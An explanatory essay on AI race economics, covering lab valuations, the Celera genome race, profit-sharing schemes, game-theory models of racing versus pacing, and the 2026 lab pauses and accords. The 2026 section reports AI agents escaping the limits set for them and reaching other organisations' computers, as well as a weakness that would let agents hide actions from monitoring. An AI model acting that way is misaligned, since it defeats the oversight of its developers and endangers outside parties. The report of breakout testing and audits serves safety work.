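The late-2026 valuations of Anthropic ($1.5 trillion) and OpenAI ($1.25 trillion) could reflect either a shared market or a single $2.75 trillion prize that Anthropic had a 55 percent chance of winning and OpenAI 45 percent. The rise in rivals' shares after ChatGPT is stronger evidence that investors expected a shared market, because in a contest for a single prize, good news about one firm should lower the value of the others. Amazon and Google may own parts of their competitors because they too expect several winners, or because they can't tell who will win.

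The labs' valuations can be justified even if they keep only an ordinary share of AI's value. If they kept 2.2 percent, their combined value of $2.75 trillion would imply total benefits of $125 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that equals about $6 trillion a year indefinitely, or 5 percent of world output. If they kept 20 percent, AI would have to add only about 0.6 percent of world output a year. An investor can therefore justify the same price by expecting either enormous benefits with an ordinary share for the labs or modest benefits with a large share. A milestone is mostly evidence about the size of the benefits.

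### The race to read the human genome

The effort to sequence human DNA, or work out the order of its roughly three billion chemical letters, shows both distortions. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to post their data online within 24 hours, whereas American policy had previously allowed six months. The rule was meant to speed up research, and perhaps also to discourage gene patenting.

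In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines, announced a company that would sequence the human genome within three years. The company, Celera, planned to sell access to its database, license commercial uses and patent some genes. It could use the public project's data as soon as they appeared, but the public laboratories couldn't use Celera's. Perkin-Elmer sold its new machines to both sides.

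Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the public project's work, promised more money. Later that year the project brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first, so that most of the genome would be public as soon as possible. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) reports that many observers attribute this to Celera's entry. The public scientists were racing partly to limit what Celera could own, much like an established firm defending its market.

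In March 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for scientists everywhere to have free access to raw genome data, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth in a day. On 26 June Venter and the leader of the public project, Francis Collins, announced together at the White House that both sides had a draft. The two sides published their drafts in different journals in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project finished in April 2003.

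During those two years, Celera could still sell access to its data. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, and anyone who developed a product from the data needed a licence. The buyers knew that the public project would publish the same genes by 2003, but Venter said, "They didn't want to wait for it." AI customers make a similar choice when they pay for the best closed model instead of waiting a few months for an open one to match it.

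Williams studied how Celera's rights affected later research. When Celera published its draft, it alone had sequenced 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a disease or trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

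Part of that gap arose because the public project had started with medically promising genes. Williams therefore also compared the same genes before and after they became public, and Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. The second comparison is the most convincing, because earlier interest in a gene didn't predict which year it became public. Scientists' knowledge of the 2003 genes stayed about a year behind their knowledge of the 2002 genes. Across her tests, Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

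Companies could in principle have avoided this loss by agreeing on licences in advance, but in chemicals and drugs, firms agree on fewer than a quarter of licences before the research. A company that negotiates after developing a test has already spent its money, so the owner of the gene can demand a high price, and a cautious company may never develop one. A business that builds on a lab's model takes a similar risk, because the lab can later raise its prices or launch a competing product.

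Williams doesn't judge whether Celera's entry was good overall, but her results allow a rough comparison. If the rights permanently reduced later research on 6 percent of genes by a quarter, the loss was 1.5 percent of all later research on genes. At a discount rate of 5 percent, having the whole genome about four months sooner would make up for that loss. Celera may have saved up to two years, though better machines would have sped up the work anyway. Its entry therefore probably did more good than the rights did harm, even though two groups paid to sequence the same genome. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment in exchange for making the genes public might have been better still, though Celera's backers would have needed to expect such a payment before they invested.

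### Sharing the prize

Several proposals would reduce the reward for winning an AI race. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any profits far larger than any company has earned. In one illustration, a company would give away 1 percent of annual profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of profits above that.

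World output is about $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at profits of $120 billion. A company that earned $2 trillion would give away about $171 billion, or 8.5 percent. If the winner of the five-firm contest gave away that share, total spending would fall only from 80 to 73. Firms would give away a great deal of money under this schedule, but the race would barely slow unless they expected to win a much larger part of the world economy.

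Who receives the money also matters. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster was 42 percent when the losing team got nothing. If the winner had to give the loser a third of the prize, losing would be worth half as much as winning, and the risk would fall to 23 percent. If that third went instead to strangers neither team cared about, the risk would stay at 42 percent, because losing would still be as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reports more hopeful results: firms would gain by joining a Windfall Clause in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. Even so, no frontier lab is known to have signed one.

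OpenAI set a different limit in 2019, capping its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Someone who invested $1 billion could receive up to $100 billion, so the cap would matter only after an extraordinary success. Until then, OpenAI had the usual reasons to compete.

OpenAI's need for money led it to abandon the cap. In early 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment but could contribute less if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. In May Sam Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong companies. OpenAI removed the cap that October and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the shares, along with a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

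The change left the nonprofit better off unless the company became extremely valuable. If the caps had totaled $1 trillion, and leaving aside the right to extra shares, the nonprofit would do better with 26 percent only while the company was worth less than about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, it would have $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The change therefore weakened the sharing in the case the cap was meant for, in which the company captured a large part of the world's wealth.

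Investors object that such limits reduce funding for useful research. When firms keep only a few percent of the value they create, taking more from them could stop projects that would benefit the world. A limit on extreme profits does less harm to ordinary projects, but it most affects companies that depend on a small chance of a huge success, such as frontier labs. A lab that accepts a limit when its rivals don't also has a harder time raising money than they do.

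Enforcement is another difficulty. A company could avoid declaring a profit by spending its income on more chips, and one that earned several percent of world output might be too powerful for a court to compel. The clause also has to do more than tax profits. If a government taxed all profits at the same rate and refunded part of the losers' research costs, this would shrink gains and costs alike, so firms in the contest would spend as much as before.

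Giving money away may not weaken founders' desire to win. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, but founders who choose where their donations go may want to win even more. Sharing profits also doesn't share control of the technology, so a promise of part of a rival's profits would do little to reassure a government that fears the rival's AI for military reasons.

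## When a milestone leads developers to slow down

A milestone can change a lab's view of the danger as well as the profit. Suppose success would be worth $100 billion to a lab, and a month's delay would cost it $3 billion in lost sales and worse odds of winning. If a month of safety work would cut the chance of a ruinous accident from 6 to 5 percent, waiting would reduce the expected loss by only $1 billion, so the lab carries on. Then its newest model does something alarming in a test, and the lab now thinks the safety work would cut the chance from 30 to 25 percent. Waiting would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, which is more than the delay would cost, so the lab waits. If the milestone had only doubled the value of success, the cost and the benefit of waiting would both have doubled, and the lab would have carried on.

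A developer loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why two firms that both want to stop might fail to.

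### When neither firm will stop first

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing, so it ends when both have stopped. A firm wants to stop once the hazard rate exceeds the rate at which its own progress raises its profit. Suppose its progress raises its profit at 50 percent a year, and the hazard rate starts at 0.1 a year and grows continuously at 40 percent a year. The two rates are then equal after about four years. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at that point, because neither would have a reason to continue once the other had stopped.

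Even that stopping point is later than the firms would like. If a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit by 25 percent a year, advancing together raises each firm's profit by only 25 percent a year, so firms that could sign a binding agreement would stop after 2.3 years.

The outcome can be much worse if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Until the other firm notices, the one that stopped loses business and the danger continues. If the time unit in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is read as a year, the hazard rate is 1 a year, so a year of racing brings disaster 63 percent of the time. In that example, racing forever is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Two firms that trust each other to be rational therefore need very little monitoring.

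This changes if each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how confident a firm must be that its rival is willing to stop before it will stop itself.

| Average time to notice a stop | Below this chance, firms always race | Above this chance, stopping first pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
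| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Between the two percentages, firms may either stop together or race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help them stop. If each firm gives the other an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop, they can stop together when detection takes four years or six months, but not when it takes one or two years.

This happens because faster detection affects two kinds of cooperation differently. When firms plan to stop on the same date, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection means it loses less by waiting. A firm that stops first benefits from faster detection because its rival follows sooner.

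The percentages are low because the hazard rate in the example is so high. Even with instant detection, a firm would need to put the chance at 13 percent if the hazard rate were 0.6, compared with about 5 percent if it were 1. The result also depends on the danger ending when development does. If finished systems stay dangerous, stopping only prevents the danger from increasing further. Firms that already face a severe but constant risk would then have no reason to stop, and a higher background risk would even make them race for longer, because they would have less of a future to protect.

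### Waiting for safety to catch up

Real labs can slow down, pause and start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to a maximum at every moment. Safety research and institutions advance steadily at a fraction g of that maximum. There is a hazard only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety has reached. *Racing* means going at full speed whatever happens. *Pacing* means that firms with equal capability advance together at the speed of safety.

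If the hazard rate is constant beyond the safety level, two numbers determine what the firms do:

pacing is possible only if hazard rate ≥ (1 − g) × (a − b)

racing is possible only if hazard rate ≤ (1 − g) × a

Here a is the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit, and b is the rate at which its rival's full-speed progress lowers that profit. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g) × (a − b), so racing is better for both if the hazard is smaller than that. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g) × a, because it loses the full benefit of the progress it forgoes. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 per year, the ranges are as follows.

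| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Either outcome | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | Hazard below 0.10 a year | 0.10 to 0.30 | Above 0.30 |
| Three-quarters of the maximum | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Above 0.15 |

In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. With a hazard of 0.2, safety at half the maximum speed and a discount rate of 30 percent, pacing is worth 50 percent more to each firm than racing. But a firm can't get that gain by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader that slows against a rival determined to race gets 1.5 percent less than if it had also raced. A public statement that changes what firms expect of each other could therefore have a large effect in this range, but very little outside it.

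A leader that paces also gives up its lead. It waits at the safety level while the follower races to catch up, and then the two advance together. If a milestone pushes capability too far beyond safety, waiting takes so long that firms prefer to race, even if they fear the risks. With the numbers just used, firms with equal capability pause if safety would catch up within about 19 months and race if it would take longer. They would therefore pause after a milestone that put capability one year ahead of safety, but race after one that put it two years ahead.

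Secrecy makes pacing harder. Labs' internal models can be months ahead of their public ones, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can race unseen until it deploys what it has built. Its rival may respond by racing too, but the first firm keeps the lead it gained. At a hazard of 0.12, pacing is sustainable only if models become visible within six months. At 0.20 the limit is almost three years, and above 0.30 pacing can be sustained whatever the delay.

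An *embedded evaluator*, an outside expert who works inside the lab and can see unreleased models, would shorten the delay. In this model, greater openness never makes pacing harder. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that finds its rival has cheated can start racing again, so it doesn't need proof before it slows down.

### A moratorium between two countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. The paper, from May, had not yet been peer reviewed. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it builds. When technological uncertainty is low and the countries start level, the chance of winning for a country that races rises from 50 to 82 percent if only the other pauses.

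A safe win is worth 1 and a loss of control costs both countries C. If the winner takes everything, a country whose rival has paused should also pause when

C > (1 ÷ 0.15) × 0.78 × rival's chance of winning if both pause − 1

The 0.78 reflects the speed gained by racing. When the countries are level, the right side is 1.6, so losing control must be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The table gives the stable outcomes for other values of C and for different leads, measured on the model's scale of capability.

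| Leader's advantage | Both race | Racing and pausing both stable | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing, because the follower will probably lose unless it cuts corners. A milestone that opens a gap can therefore lead one country to pause and the other to hurry. Both are more willing to pause when the winner's advantage is smaller. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value, the limits for evenly matched countries would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9.

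Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They point to expert warnings, the safety summits held since 2023, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government's C is above 1.6 or 2.8. The countries also move only once in the model, so neither can threaten to punish the other for breaking a moratorium. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that threat sustains pacing.

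### The slowdown of 2026

On 24 February Anthropic introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking care only when it is far ahead. A rule like this gives no protection in a close race, when a lab is most tempted to cut corners.

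In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the means to slow down but didn't call for an immediate slowdown. They numbered 1,171 in an early version, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and later rose to 1,386.

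By August, progress at the frontier seemed to have slowed without a formal agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the labs to racing drivers who slow down behind a safety car. Most of the pauses that year followed incidents in which AI agents got past the limits set for them, in some cases reaching other organisations' computers.

| Developer | What it held back | When | What followed |
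|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Its largest planned training run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training and outside cyber tests | Several weeks, announced 31 August | |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September | Resumed 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported 28 September | Released Astra 6.2 by late November |
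| Anthropic | Main training of its next flagship model | November | Start planned for January or later |

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, and committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis expressed support. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

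Governments moved towards more oversight without limiting the speed of AI development. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Four days later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Both measures could help rivals learn what the others are doing.

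OpenAI ended its September pause after changing its security and blocking its models' access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. The testing organisations METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs. The review told OpenAI about problems it needed to know about, but the reviewers had much less access than a permanent evaluator would have.

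### From pauses to limits

In November OpenAI proposed measuring the pace of AI development by *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), Pachocki suggested that labs agree on a perplexity level and not go below it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI published figures of 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity as normally defined can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on another scale.

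A shared limit of this kind would be a step towards the common rule in Gan's model. Pachocki did not specify a first threshold, and labs would have to trust each other's numbers or let someone audit them. A lab could also improve its model's reasoning without changing its perplexity. A limit might then lead labs to put more effort into methods whose gains perplexity doesn't measure, and the frontier would move faster than one would expect from the agreed number.

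On 30 November Amodei published a sequel to his essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and a model that better matched human values, and that no safety incident caused the delay. The company was moving dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

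A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become.

### Whether rivals followed

Rivals copied Anthropic's promises more readily than its pauses. OpenAI quickly matched the commitment to embedded evaluators. But the pauses in August and September came after each company had found problems in its own systems, and both would probably have paused anyway. The pauses are good evidence that a frightening result can slow a lab down, but they provide little evidence about reciprocity, which both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers depend on.

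Anthropic's November delay is a better test because no incident forced it. OpenAI replied with a proposal about limits, which is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a model. It is too early to judge whether others will follow. A six-week delay is small compared with the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin*, so a rival can learn only a little from it about how far Anthropic would go.

The change of mood in September fits the middle range of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which the same firms can race or pace themselves depending on what they expect other firms to do. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the summer's incidents raised every lab's estimate of the danger. If expectations about other firms caused the change, one large lab that openly sped up could restart the race, whereas most labs would stay careful if they had come to see the danger as very high.

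Neither Anthropic's public offering nor OpenAI's fundraising isolates the effect of a pause on funding. Anthropic called for a slower pace in a September essay and still raised $81.3 billion from new shareholders in November, more than any previous public offering. But its delay became public eleven days after the shares began trading, so buyers in the offering couldn't have taken it into account. OpenAI lowered its fundraising target in the same season, after its pauses but also after investors learned that its revenue was about $20 billion a year lower than they had thought.

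The pauses were also short compared with how long a lead usually lasts. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and roughly one in September, about three weeks in total, while the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is seven weeks. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, Anthropic would fall 1.6 points behind during its six-week pause if it made no progress. That is more than the 0.3 points that separated the two best models in June but less than the uncertainty in their scores, so a six-week delay could lose a lab first place without leaving it noticeably behind.

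The labs also kept releasing new work while they talked about slowing down. *AI #196*, thezvi's newsletter from late November, describes new OpenAI models, a well-received Google model called Gemini Neon, and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. Labs may have begun this work long before September, so it doesn't show that the promises were empty. But a slowdown would have been hard to see from releases alone.

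### Whether China would press ahead

The most common objection to restraint is that someone else will take the lead. Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive presented a plan for superintelligence in September 2025, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work through means such as distillation, published research and theft. It calls this *drafting*, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

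If American labs advance more slowly, Chinese labs have less to learn from. If American labs instead keep building at the same speed but release each model six months later, Chinese labs would learn from models that are six months older. ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay about the same or even widen in this case, though a Chinese model might look closer to the best public one. The delay would allow time for safety tests without slowing progress inside the labs.

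Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, but by less than you might expect from the size of the cut. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, keeping a lab at half the compute it would otherwise have had sets it back 3.6 months. That would erase more than half of a six-month lead if Chinese labs didn't slow down, and less if they did.

By these estimates, the United States appears able to slow down modestly on its own without losing its lead, but a long slowdown looks riskier. Chinese labs could put more effort into original research as drafting behind American labs became less useful, and a lead of a few months leaves little room for error in estimates that nobody can check directly. The country model adds another reason for caution, because a follower may race just when the leader is far enough ahead to feel safe pausing.

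### Whether restraint protects the leaders

Fudenberg and Koh cite another objection, made by the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. The law Amodei proposes in his second essay could have this effect. It would require risk assessments before each new training run, tests by the government or licensed auditors, and evaluators inside companies. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous. A company with billions in revenue can pay for these measures far more easily than a new one, and a limit on frontier development would also protect today's leaders from being overtaken.

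The theory supports the suspicion in another way, because it shows that firms can have selfish reasons to favour a slower race. In the example above, pacing was worth 50 percent more to both firms than racing, but the calculation left out customers, who might wait longer for better medicines or cheaper services. However, the firms in the model gain because pacing spares them the risk of a disaster, and they ignore any harm to others when they decide. If a disaster would also hurt the public, the public gains from pacing too.

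Whether a rule protects people or incumbents depends on whom it covers. A rule for only the largest training runs would not affect most new companies until they reached the frontier. A rule that required a licence for every capable model would shut many of them out, including developers who give their models away. An agreement among the leading labs to share a speed limit would also have to account for newcomers, because a firm outside the agreement could catch up with or overtake the members while they kept to it.
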